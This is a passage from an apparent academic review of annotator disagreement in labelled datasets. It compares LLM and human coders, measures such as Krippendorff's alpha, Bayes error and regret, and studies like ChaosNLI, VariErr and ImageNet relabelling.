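All of these results come from models that are several generations old. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide newer evidence from another field, political science, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 texts from the material of each of 14 published studies and had people and models answer one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy or whether a speech in parliament used emotive rhetoric. The annotators were 13 language models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), along with three human coders and 165 crowd workers. All of them used the same codebooks, which are written rules for assigning the labels.

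To compare tasks, Nakamura and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than random labels in the same proportions would. It can be much lower than raw agreement when one answer is rare. On commercial issues, for instance, two coders gave the same answer 90 per cent of the time. Because nearly all the answers were "no", random pairs of answers would have differed only about 16 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.16, or roughly 0.37.

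| What the coders looked for | Pairs of coders who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less among themselves. In the seven tasks with the higher alphas, agreement among the human coders averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven tasks, the human average was 0.28, and the same twelve models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

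Nakamura and colleagues then looked at individual texts. They set aside each of the three coders in turn, called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and checked how often the models matched the coder they had set aside. In the more reliable tasks, agreement averaged about 0.89 on the clear texts and 0.66 on the ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, it averaged about 0.81 and 0.65. A split between two coders shows only that a text is contested, so "ambiguous" is a strong word for the second group.

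Part of this drop again comes from how the labels are computed. With yes-or-no labels, when two coders disagree, the third must side with one of them. The held-out coder is therefore always in the two-to-one majority on a contested text. A label decided by one vote is only as reliable as a single vote, so no reader could match such labels very often.

A human benchmark exists for the clear texts. In the more reliable tasks, the coders were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135, which implies that the held-out coder matched the other two on about 93 per cent of the clear texts. The models scored slightly lower, at 0.89. There is no equivalent figure for contested texts, so the models' 0.66 doesn't show whether they did any worse than a fourth person would have.

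Disagreement among the models is better evidence, because the score doesn't use human labels. Nakamura and colleagues measure it with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, so it runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.5 for an even split. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. Two dissenters among the 13 models would give a score of about 0.250. The models therefore mostly agreed even on the texts that divided the coders, but much less consistently than on the rest.

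A pattern like this could arise if weak models fail on texts that strong ones handle. Nakamura and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. They gave seven of the smaller models 64 versions of the instructions and counted how often each model's answers changed. For every model except Mistral 7B, the answers varied more on the texts the coders had disagreed on.

The study's three human coders are the paper's own authors, which is an obvious weakness, and they knew which result would support their argument. They are doctoral students in political science, but they had no training in these tasks, ran no pilot round and didn't discuss difficult cases. They worked this way so that people and models would have exactly the same information, and they accept that a trained team would probably agree more often.

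One check reused the instructions and the four coders' labels from an earlier study of nostalgia in party politics. Disagreement among the models averaged 0.163 on texts where those coders agreed and 0.304 where they didn't. In a second study, with three categories and six coders, the rise was smaller, from 0.276 to 0.364, and could be due to chance.

They also recruited five subject specialists for two of the 14 tasks. Pairs of specialists agreed 93 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed least. Each specialist labelled only 20 texts, but 60 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two answers.

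The crowd workers followed the same pattern less closely. Their average Gini impurity was 0.27 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.37 where the coders split. They agreed less with the coders than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33 on a sample that deliberately included many contested texts. On the two tasks that the specialists labelled, agreement among crowd workers was no lower on the texts that divided the models (66 per cent) than on the easier ones (60 per cent). Random mistakes on easy texts would produce this result, so careless annotators can hide an overlap between the texts that divide people and those that divide models.

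### Rewriting the codebook

The three coders' disagreements could come from the texts or from the rules they applied. Nakamura and colleagues tested the rules in one task, which involves deciding whether passages from American deliberations during Cold War crises are about an adversary's domestic politics. In one passage, the speaker discusses both diplomatic steps to calm the border between Angola and Zaire and military aid reaching an Angolan faction. A coder needs to know how to label a passage that mixes topics like this.

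Nakamura and colleagues' first codebook gave little guidance. They had used a language model to help reconstruct it from the published article, because most studies don't release their coding instructions. The revised version had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders on the same texts rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse with the revised codebook than with the first, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

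The coders had helped to write the new rules and had already read the texts, so some of their improvement may come from practice or from a shared understanding that the written rules don't capture. The crowd workers offer a cleaner test. Nakamura and colleagues assigned them at random to tasks, including the old and new versions of this one, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Average Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Agreement with the three coders rose only from 60 to 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with 10 workers in one group and 12 in the other. The clearer rules seem to have helped people who hadn't written them, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

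Kalouli, Real and colleagues found almost no gain from more detailed instructions on controversial NLI pairs. The two results are compatible, because a rule can settle whether a passage that mixes diplomacy and military aid counts as political, but writing one for every vague word in ordinary English is much harder. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule to label every unclear text "no" would raise agreement but could still misrepresent the texts. For the disagreement that remains, they propose bounding a corpus-wide average by letting each ambiguous text take either label.

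### Ambiguous or just difficult?

An item with one correct answer can also divide people and models if it is hard enough. If a person misreads a complicated sentence and a model handles it badly, both will give the wrong label, and the overlap will look just like the one that ambiguity produces. Phang and colleagues find low agreement among annotators on the items that are hardest for models, but say they can't tell whether those items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

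The specialists' agreement on the contested texts was 60 per cent, the same as the three non-specialists'. This counts somewhat against difficulty as the cause of the disagreement, because if the texts had correct answers that were hard to find, people who publish on the subject should find them more often and so agree more with one another. The codebook experiment also suggests that the rules were unclear, although better instructions can make a difficult item easier as well as settle an ambiguous one.

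Nakamura and colleagues also checked whether disagreement could be predicted from a text's length, rare words, hedging, negation, pronouns with several possible referents, or defects such as misspellings. Only length had a clear effect, and only on the human coders. If texts were contested mainly because they were hard to read, several of these features should have mattered, so the disagreement seems to come more from unclear category boundaries. For example, a speech full of thanks and praise is easy to understand, but it isn't obvious whether routine parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric.

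The case for difficulty is stronger in NLI, where a second group of 100 people usually reached the same majority label as the first on contested items, and the models often didn't. If these items were all evenly balanced between defensible readings, the two groups would often have reached different majorities. Many of the items evidently have an answer that most attentive people prefer. A label with 30 per cent support can still be defensible, but many of the models' departures from the majority could be ordinary mistakes.

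People and models can also make the same mistake. A model that relies on shared words will choose "entailment" on the Salisbury item, as most annotators did, and its answer will count as correct. The overlap between model errors and human disagreement leaves out such cases because they are never counted as errors. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that equal rates of agreement give little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models. That is fair as a claim about consistency, but two groups of annotators can be equally consistent and share a bias that leads both to the same mistakes.

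The importance of each explanation probably varies by task. Loosely defined categories account for much of the disagreement in the political-science texts, at least in the one task where anyone tested this. The contested NLI items seem to include both ambiguous and difficult ones, and we can't tell them apart just from the overlap between model errors and human disagreement.

### Items chosen because they fool a model

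The share of contested items among a model's errors also depends on how accurate the model is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, 900 are clear and 100 are evenly split between two labels. A weak model mislabels 20 per cent of the clear items (180 errors) and differs from the gold label on half of the split ones (50 errors), so contested items make up 22 per cent of its errors. A stronger model mislabels only 2 per cent of the clear items (18 errors) but still differs from the gold label on about 50 of the split ones, because nothing in the text determines which way the vote went. Contested items then make up 74 per cent of its errors.

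Whether models err on the items that divide people matters because researchers often build harder tests from items that existing models get wrong. Phang and colleagues studied one such method, called AFLite. It uses a model, known as the adversary, to compute a numerical representation of each item. It then trains many simple classifiers on these representations, using random subsets of the training items, and removes every test item that most of the classifiers label correctly. It repeats this process on the remaining items until a round removes only a few.

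The researchers ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. The strongest adversary left a set of MNLI items on which no model scored above 45 per cent, although most had scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full set. The five original annotators also agreed less on the remaining items, and agreement fell further with stronger adversaries. Agreement was high on the items AFLite removed in the first round, whichever adversary it used. Stronger adversaries didn't consistently leave fewer SNLI or MNLI items, so smaller sets alone don't explain the trend.

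A test built this way compares models largely on the items with the least reliable gold labels. With the stronger adversaries, all the models scored about 35 to 45 per cent on the remaining SNLI and MNLI items, and their ranking varied greatly between adversaries. Phang and colleagues don't object to including contested items, but argue that they should be scored against the whole label distribution.

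Li and Michael explain why the search favours contested items even when the model has nothing left to learn from them. Suppose the search looks for items with a high cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labels that people give. That loss is the entropy of the human labels plus the distance between the model's probabilities and the human ones. People are evenly split between "entailment" and "neutral" on the parachute item, so a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a distance of zero but a loss of 1 bit. On an item where everyone agrees, a model that gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 has a loss of −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. The search would pick the parachute item, although the model can learn only from the other one. Subtracting the human entropy from the loss reverses the order, because it leaves 0 bits for the parachute item and 0.74 for the other.

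That correction is expensive because it requires many labels per item. Adversarial NLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to fool a model, used a cheaper substitute, keeping an item only if several other people confirmed its label. Li and Michael suspected that this overcorrects, because it also removes ambiguous items on which the model is wrongly certain. They trained one model on Adversarial NLI alone, another on SNLI and MNLI, and a third on all three datasets, then compared them on ChaosNLI. The three models had similar accuracy, but the one trained only on Adversarial NLI was far more confident, and its probabilities were much further from the distributions of human labels, especially on contested items.

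The missing ambiguous items may not be the only reason, since Adversarial NLI differs from the test items in other ways. The people who wrote its items may also have preferred clear-cut mistakes from the start. The model trained on all three datasets didn't show the problem, but SNLI and MNLI together supplied more than five times as many training items as Adversarial NLI. Li and Michael leave open how few SNLI and MNLI items would have been enough.

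## When is a departure from the gold label a real error?

Researchers have to decide what makes an answer wrong before they can count a model's errors on contested items. They use at least five standards, which mostly give the same result on easy items. If every annotator chooses "entailment" and the instructions support that choice, "contradiction" is wrong under all five. On contested items, the same answer can be an error under one standard and acceptable under another.

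### Five standards for a wrong answer

For an item x, let pᵢ be the share of annotators who choose label i, qᵢ the probability the model assigns to label i, and c the label the model chooses.

| Standard | The model is wrong if | Assumption about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | c is not the label with the largest pᵢ | Each item has one true label, and most annotators find it |
| Defensible set | c is not in S, the set of acceptable labels | Several labels can be right, but others are clearly wrong |
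| Regret | max pᵢ − p_c is above zero, and more so as it grows | The more people choose a label, the better it is |
| Label distribution | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² is above zero, and more so as it grows | The truth about an item is how people divide over it |
| Written rule | c ≠ R(x), the label that the instructions assign to x | The instructions settle the answer, whatever people choose |

The majority label is the usual standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as normal practice for checking language models that act as judges, rating other models' outputs in place of people. Under this standard, a majority of 51 in 100 counts as much as a unanimous vote.

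One MNLI item in ChaosNLI has a majority nearly that narrow. In the premise, some men go out for a drink after work and find a tall blonde woman with "a fabulous face and figure" at the bar. The hypothesis is that the men didn't appreciate her figure. When Nie and colleagues collected new labels, 56 of 100 annotators chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neutral". A model that answers "neutral" is wrong by the majority standard, but its answer seems defensible because the premise doesn't describe how the men reacted.

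Someone has to decide which answers belong in a defensible set. Guerdan and colleagues would ask each rater to select every option that seems reasonable, and accept the options that at least a chosen share of raters select. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, instead had a panel of experts review 676 apparent mistakes by an image model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One photograph of an unbaked bagel was labelled "dough", and another model had reasonably answered "bagel". In 298 of the 676 cases, the panel decided that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. It upheld the other 378 as mistakes, and considered about 40 per cent of those obvious to anyone who understood the categories.

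The label-distribution standard applies to the model's probabilities, not the label it chooses. Suppose a cautious model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.51 on the blonde item and "contradiction" 0.49, while a confident model gives "contradiction" 0.99. The cautious model chooses the minority label, but the squared distance between its probabilities and the human label shares is 0.01, compared with 0.37 for the confident model. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses a closely related measure, the Brier score. The more common check compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, which has no clear meaning when no single label is right.

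*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls the view that each item has one correct label "prescriptive" and the view that several readings can be valid "descriptive". A written rule is prescriptive, so it can overrule a majority. For example, most annotators chose "entailment" for the item where Sir James nods, but "neutral" fits the instructions better. But rules have gaps. Without guidance on whether two sentences describe the same boat, R(x) has no value for the item about the sinking boats.

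The choice of standard can also change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Each human rater had given one answer, and the lowest option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so we don't know how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the raters' decisions to keep or remove a comment 61 per cent of the time and Mistral Small 6 per cent. If 30 per cent would, the figures become 55 and 84 per cent. Scoring against the majority label selects Sonnet in both cases. The 30 per cent is an assumption, but the data can't rule it out.

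### Unavoidable disagreement and regret

Regret comes from a simple question about how often a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with the model. The model's label has a share p_c of the votes, so the chance of disagreement is 1 − p_c. Write p_max for the largest share that any label has. Adding and subtracting it gives

1 − p_c = (1 − p_max) + (p_max − p_c)

The quantity 1 − p_max is the disagreement that would remain if the model gave the most popular label. This part is unavoidable because no single label can do better. The regret, p_max − p_c, is the extra disagreement from choosing a less popular label.

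| Item | Votes per 100 | Model's answer | Chance of disagreement | Unavoidable part | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 50 entailment, 50 neutral | Either of these | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blonde | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral | Neutral | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Headphones | 93 neutral, 7 entailment | Entailment | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The chances of disagreement on the parachute and headphones items differ by less than a factor of two, but the disagreement is entirely unavoidable on the parachute item and almost entirely regret on the headphones item. The blonde item is close to the parachute item. With 100 votes, its regret of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.10, so another hundred people could easily produce a tie.

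The unavoidable part of the error, averaged over a dataset, is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach if each test label came from one randomly drawn annotator. A model's average regret is its error rate minus the Bayes error. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error for tasks with two labels. They take the share of annotators who chose the less popular label for each item and average it over all items. This doesn't require a model or the items themselves.

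One test used small greyscale pictures of clothing, with the ten categories merged into two groups. An image model disagreed with a randomly drawn human label 3.85 per cent of the time, and the estimated Bayes error was 3.48 per cent. The average regret, which is the difference between the two, was therefore about 0.37 percentage points, and roughly nine-tenths of the disagreement was unavoidable.

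A score that doesn't separate real errors from unavoidable disagreement is easy to misread. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method by Gordon and colleagues that scores a model against each annotator's own stable opinion, and reports that this drastically lowered some performance figures. Such a score is a good guide to how often individual users will disagree with a model, but part of the drop comes from disagreement that no other choice of labels would have removed.

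Small numbers of annotators distort the split between the two parts. Suppose five people label an item on which the wider population is evenly divided. The less popular label gets one vote with probability 10/32 and two votes with probability 20/32, so its average share is

(10/32 × 0.2) + (20/32 × 0.4) ≈ 0.31

The true unavoidable part is 0.50, and the missing 0.19 is wrongly counted as regret, whichever of the two labels the model chose. With 100 annotators, this distortion falls to about 0.04. On an item that divides people 90 to 10, it is negligible even with five annotators.

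Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this estimate of the Bayes error is never too high on average. With m annotators per item, their bound on the average underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m where there is a clear majority. Near an even split, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so the most contested items need the most labels.

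Replacing the annotators with a model's stated probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If half the items in a dataset are clearly "yes" and half are clearly "no", a model that gives every item a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the items it rates at 0.5 are "yes". Its probabilities imply a Bayes error of 50 per cent, although the true figure is zero. Ushio and colleagues show that a standard correction can recover the true figure, but only if the model's probabilities rank the items in the right order.

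### When the majority is mistaken

Using regret means treating the annotators as the authority on each item. On the Salisbury item, "entailment" beat the better answer, "neutral", by 68 votes to 27. A model that answers "neutral" therefore has a regret of 0.41, while one that answers "entailment" has a regret of zero.

Regret measures how far a label's share of the votes falls below that of the most popular label, not whether the label is defensible. If many annotators make the same mistake, the wrong label can have low regret even when it isn't the most popular. On the item about Nur Jahan's father, 45 annotators chose "neutral", 31 "contradiction" and 24 "entailment". "Contradiction" is defensible and has a regret of 0.14. "Entailment" is wrong because it depends on confusing her father with her husband, yet its regret is only 0.21.

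Whether the annotators are the right authority depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether a comment offends the people who use a forum, the label describes those people's reactions, and a large, representative vote nearly settles it. If the question is which insect appears in a photograph, votes are only evidence, and often weak. Vasudevan and colleagues describe an image labeled "bee" that a model classified as "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a type of fly.

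NLI falls between these cases, because researchers disagree about whether "entailment" means what a typical reader would infer or what must be true. A researcher who reports regret on NLI items assumes the first definition, whatever the annotators' instructions said. Calculating the shares from experts' labels would bring regret closer to the second definition, unless the experts share a misconception.

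### Who answered, and how

The unavoidable part of the disagreement depends on who labels the examples and under what conditions. Ishida and colleagues discovered this when an image model had a lower error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, than the Bayes error they had estimated from about 50 human labels per picture. This should have been impossible, because the Bayes error is the lowest error rate any model can achieve.

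Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error rate was still below the estimated limit on a newly collected test set. The better explanation was that the two sets of labels came from different tasks. The original labels began as search terms for full-sized photographs, and people only filtered out mismatches afterwards. The later annotators saw only the shrunken versions and had to choose among ten categories, so they were less certain. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from those later annotators, its error rate rose to the estimated limit or slightly above it.

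Combining groups of annotators can also hide regret. Suppose 90 per cent of one group calls a comment toxic and 90 per cent of another, equally large group calls it harmless. The combined vote is evenly split, so neither answer has any regret. Within each group, however, the minority answer has a regret of 0.80. Separate figures for each group would reveal the conflict, but not which group to follow. Chew and colleagues point out that a stable division can reflect unequal expertise, with specialists on one side and novices on the other.

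The form of the question also matters, because asking annotators to pick one label doesn't show whether they would accept another. An even split can arise because every annotator finds both labels reasonable and picks one arbitrarily, or because half accept only one label and half accept only the other. Regret is zero in both cases, although everyone would accept the model's answer in the first and half would reject it in the second. A large regret doesn't prove that annotators would reject the answer either, because 93 people may prefer "neutral" while still finding "entailment" acceptable.

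Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't distinguish these situations using forced choices alone, even if annotators make no mistakes. Their solution is to let annotators select every reasonable label, or to add an option for items with more than one reasonable label.

### Bias that no single item reveals

On an evenly split item, a model has no regret whichever side it takes. If it takes the same side every time, its regret is still zero on each item, but its answers as a whole no longer resemble those of the annotators. To detect this, compare how often the model chooses label k with the average share of annotators who choose it:

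Bₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ [1(cⱼ = k) − pⱼₖ]

Here n is the number of items, cⱼ is the model's label for item j, pⱼₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k for that item, and 1(cⱼ = k) equals 1 if the model chose k and 0 otherwise. A model that answers "entailment" on 100 items whose annotators split evenly between "entailment" and another label has a bias of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 towards "entailment".

An overall figure can still miss a bias that depends on the subject. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether each of 100 comments about politicians is toxic.

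| Comments about | Number | Annotators who say "toxic" | Comments the model calls toxic | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 50 | 50% | 100% | +0.50 |
| Party B | 50 | 50% | 0% | −0.50 |
| Both parties | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model's regret is zero on every comment and it has no overall bias, but it would remove every contested comment about one party and none about the other. Researchers therefore have to run the check separately for each group that might matter.

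Guerdan and colleagues define a similar measure, but they first turn the human votes into yes-or-no decisions. If a comment counts as toxic whenever at least half the raters say so, every evenly split comment counts as toxic, and a model that calls all of them toxic appears unbiased. The raw vote shares are better for this purpose because they preserve the raters' disagreement.

Even with raw shares, a bias can come from reducing each comment's votes to one label rather than from a model error. If 40 per cent of annotators call each of 100 comments toxic, the most popular answer is "not toxic" for all of them. A model that always gives this answer has zero regret but a bias of −0.40 on the label "toxic". The check is easiest to interpret on items that are close to evenly split, where choosing the less popular label would add almost no regret. No published study appears to have run it on such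 items alone.

The practical damage depends on how many items are contested. The bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose, which let each ambiguous text take either label, show how large it can be. If 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly emotive and another 100 are ambiguous, the true share of emotive speeches lies between 30 and 40 per cent. A model with no regret on the ambiguous speeches could still produce any figure in that range. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, because missing ambiguous texts would make the range too narrow.

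### Sorting difficult, underspecified and ambiguous items

None of these measures explains why people disagree about an item. To find out, researchers can change one condition at a time, collect new labels and see whether the disagreement shrinks. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) distinguishes difficult items, which a sufficiently expert annotator can handle, from ambiguous ones, which even an expert wouldn't know how to label. The paper treats ambiguity as a product of the item and the guidelines together, so it is worth testing whether better guidelines would remove it.

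| What changes | What stays the same | Likely explanation if disagreement shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the annotators, who are new but similar | Instructions and evidence | Slips or a small sample |
| More expertise, time or evidence | Instructions | Difficulty |
| Clearer instructions | Type of annotator and evidence | Underspecification |

If the disagreement persists after all of these changes, the item is probably ambiguous. Researchers need to relabel the item with new but similar annotators because items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less of it the next time, even if nothing else changes. Nie and colleagues collected such labels for the headphones item, and its three-to-two vote became 93 to 7.

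Vasudevan and colleagues' review of ImageNet comes closest to a test of expertise and evidence. Five reviewers voted on each of 221 predictions that no earlier panel had considered, then discussed every case on which they weren't unanimous. In several cases, one reviewer noticed something the others had missed and changed the result. One prediction was "taxi", for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. A reviewer recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city, and found pictures of taxis there with the same model of car and type of number plate, so the group could tell that the prediction was right and the image had been difficult rather than ambiguous.

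The review had confounds, though. The panel also used a labelling guide and example images to define the categories, so clearer rules may account for some of the changes. The reviewers could see the model's prediction and its confidence, which might have made them more willing to accept its answer. Discussion can also lead people to agree out of deference. A better test would give experts the same instructions as everyone else, hide the model's answer and collect their labels independently. Nakamura and colleagues collected independent labels from subject specialists on a small scale. They found no systematic evidence that the specialists disagreed with the three non-specialist coders more than those coders disagreed among themselves. No study seems to have varied only the time available.

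Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook is the best example of clearer instructions. It greatly improved agreement on the same texts, which suggests that the original rules were underspecified.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared a remedy for individual annotators' uncertainty with one for disagreement between annotators. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments, using a tool that measured both uncertainty and disagreement. Chen and Zhang call individual uncertainty "ambiguity" and attribute it to missing context, which is narrower than the meaning used here. They added context to reduce it. To reduce disagreement, they had annotators discuss items and turn the results into guidelines.

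| Remedy | Items | Reduction for word pairs | Reduction for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | The tenth with the most individual uncertainty | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | The tenth with the most disagreement | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Adding context to every item increased disagreement between people by about 2 per cent for word pairs and 3.5 per cent for comments. This supports the idea that different items need different remedies. In a simulation that matched the remedy to the item, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant once the calculation included items that received neither remedy.

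Context also complicates the sorting test, which can identify difficulty only if the evidence helps people judge the item as it stands. Recognising the bridge helped answer the original question because the bridge was already in the photograph. But adding a sentence to an ambiguous text can create a new question by ruling out some of the original readings. The original text may still have been ambiguous, even if disagreement then shrinks.

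Rewriting a sentence to have one clear meaning is still a useful direct test for ambiguity. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that annotators' agreement on ambiguous NLI items rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after each ambiguous sentence was replaced with such rewrites. These figures are Fleiss's kappa, which also allows for chance agreement. Annotators judged the intended readings plausible 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for a decoy. On average, 93.7 per cent of them accepted all the intended readings of a sentence. Most of these annotators could therefore see more than one meaning, and much of the original disagreement came from having to choose a single label.

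In that experiment, the researchers started with items they already considered ambiguous and didn't check whether the disagreement would have persisted with expert annotators or clearer instructions. No published study appears to have put one set of contested items through every step. The number of labels needed is a practical obstacle. Researchers would need about 40 annotators for each version of the task to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from an even split to 80–20 on one item, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With fewer, they can still test groups of similar items, such as those that depend on a vague word, but they can't be confident about any one item.

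## Can wrong labels be told apart from defensible minority labels?

If one annotator in four chooses "contradiction", that person may have made a mistake or noticed a reading that the others missed. The vote is the same either way, and collecting more votes only shows how common the label is. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore also asked annotators for their reasons when building the VariErr dataset.

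### Annotators as judges of their own labels

The 500 items came from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, so earlier annotators had already disagreed on all of them. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they could give an item more than one label, with a one-sentence explanation for each, or answer "I don't know". They produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

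At least a month later, each annotator saw all the label-explanation pairs for an item together, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The four annotators each judged all 1,933 pairs, including their own, for a total of 7,732 judgements. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it.

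In one item, the premise is that some unnamed people in Asia made little effort to convert the inhabitants or expand inland, despite the Jesuit presence there. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped convert local people, allowing them to expand their territory.

| Label | Annotator | Explanation (shortened) | Own later verdict | Others who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1 | Both sentences suggest that the speaker doesn't understand | No | 0 of 3 |
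| Contradiction | 1 | The Jesuits made little effort to convert people or expand | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | They didn't try to expand | Don't know | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 3 | The Jesuits made no effort to convert people or expand | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 4 | They made little effort, so they didn't help | Yes | 3 of 3 |

"Entailment" is an error because only annotator 1 chose it and later rejected the explanation for it. That explanation has nothing to do with Jesuits and may have been meant for a different item. "Contradiction" stays because three of its four supporters still accept their explanations.

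The item also shows how this procedure, which asks annotators to check their own work, can miss a misreading they share. The premise describes what "they" failed to do despite the Jesuits, who may have converted many people on their own. "Neutral" therefore seems at least defensible, but nobody chose it, and the procedure only tests labels that somebody gave. Two of the explanations for "contradiction" attribute the lack of effort to the Jesuits, and all four judges accepted both.

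### Which labels survived

Counting each label once per item, the annotators gave 878 labels and later abandoned 129 of them.

| Label | Given in the first round | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 129 | 15% |

Annotators rarely gave up the label "neutral", perhaps because it is easy to defend. It only requires the premise to leave something open, and a determined reader can nearly always find something.

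The 749 remaining labels average 1.5 per item, down from 1.76, so most of the variation persisted after each annotator had a chance to withdraw labels.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the items, or 37.6 per cent. That figure must count something broader than label errors, since 129 label errors can affect at most 129 items. It probably counts items on which someone rejected at least one of their own explanations. There were 221 such rejections, many of which didn't remove a label because another annotator still supported it.

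The results depend heavily on who does the judging. If a label survives only when at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its explanations, just 642 labels remain and the number of errors rises from 129 to 236. At least 107 labels had a supporter who stood by them but no explanation that most of the others accepted. These minority labels are the hardest to classify, and treating them all as errors would bring back majority rule. Agreement on the labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-judgement and to 0.69 after peer judgement. Part of that last increase is automatic, because the peer test removes whatever most of the others reject.

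### Mistaken, or persuaded?

An annotator may reject their own earlier explanation because it was careless or because someone else's argument now looks better. In one VariErr item, the premise is that students of human misery can savour its underlying sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 chose "neutral" because the text doesn't make clear whether they would be delighted. Annotator 2 chose "entailment" because savouring something implies delight. In the second round, annotator 1 rejected their own explanation and accepted annotator 2's.

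The rejected explanation was sound, and annotators 3 and 4 both accepted it. "Neutral" was kept only because annotator 3 had also chosen it and stood by it. Without annotator 3, a defensible label would have counted as an error because its only supporter had apparently changed their mind.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid annotators' names to reduce group pressure, but the explanations could still sway them. To measure that influence, the study could have had some annotators judge their own explanations before seeing anyone else's. It had no such group, so we don't know how many of the 129 errors are slips and how many are changes of mind. A change of mind isn't always a correction, since it can replace one reasonable reading with another.

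Some of the rejections also reflect how strict the annotators were. In another item, Tommy brings a picture down on "his head" as "he" steps across a threshold, and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose "entailment", although the sentence could just as well describe Tommy hitting someone else. In the second round, annotator 3 accepted all five explanations, which covered all three labels, while annotator 4 rejected all five, including their own.

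Chew and colleagues roughly estimate that an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical than average has about 3.3 times the odds of rejecting their own explanation. A label that only one annotator chose is therefore more likely to be counted as an "error" if that annotator is strict rather than lenient.

Chew and colleagues also provide some evidence for the definition. On items the researchers classed as ambiguous, annotators had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of later rejecting their own explanation. Departing from the majority is therefore quite different from giving up one's own label. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

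### How automatic detectors work

Asking four people to explain and review every label is slow. In VariErr, the first round took each annotator about 26 hours and the second about 15. Automatic detectors instead flag labels that are hard for a model to learn.

One approach uses training dynamics, the record of how a model's predictions change as it learns. The model goes through the training data several times, and each pass is an epoch. If pₑ is the probability it gives to an item's recorded label after epoch e, the average over E epochs is

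μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

A typical label soon gets a high probability because many similar items have the same label. A label that conflicts with those of similar items keeps a low probability until the model memorises it, if it ever does. The detector ranks labels by μ and treats those with the lowest values as the most suspicious. A training-dynamics map plots μ against the standard deviation of pₑ, which shows how much the probability changed during training.

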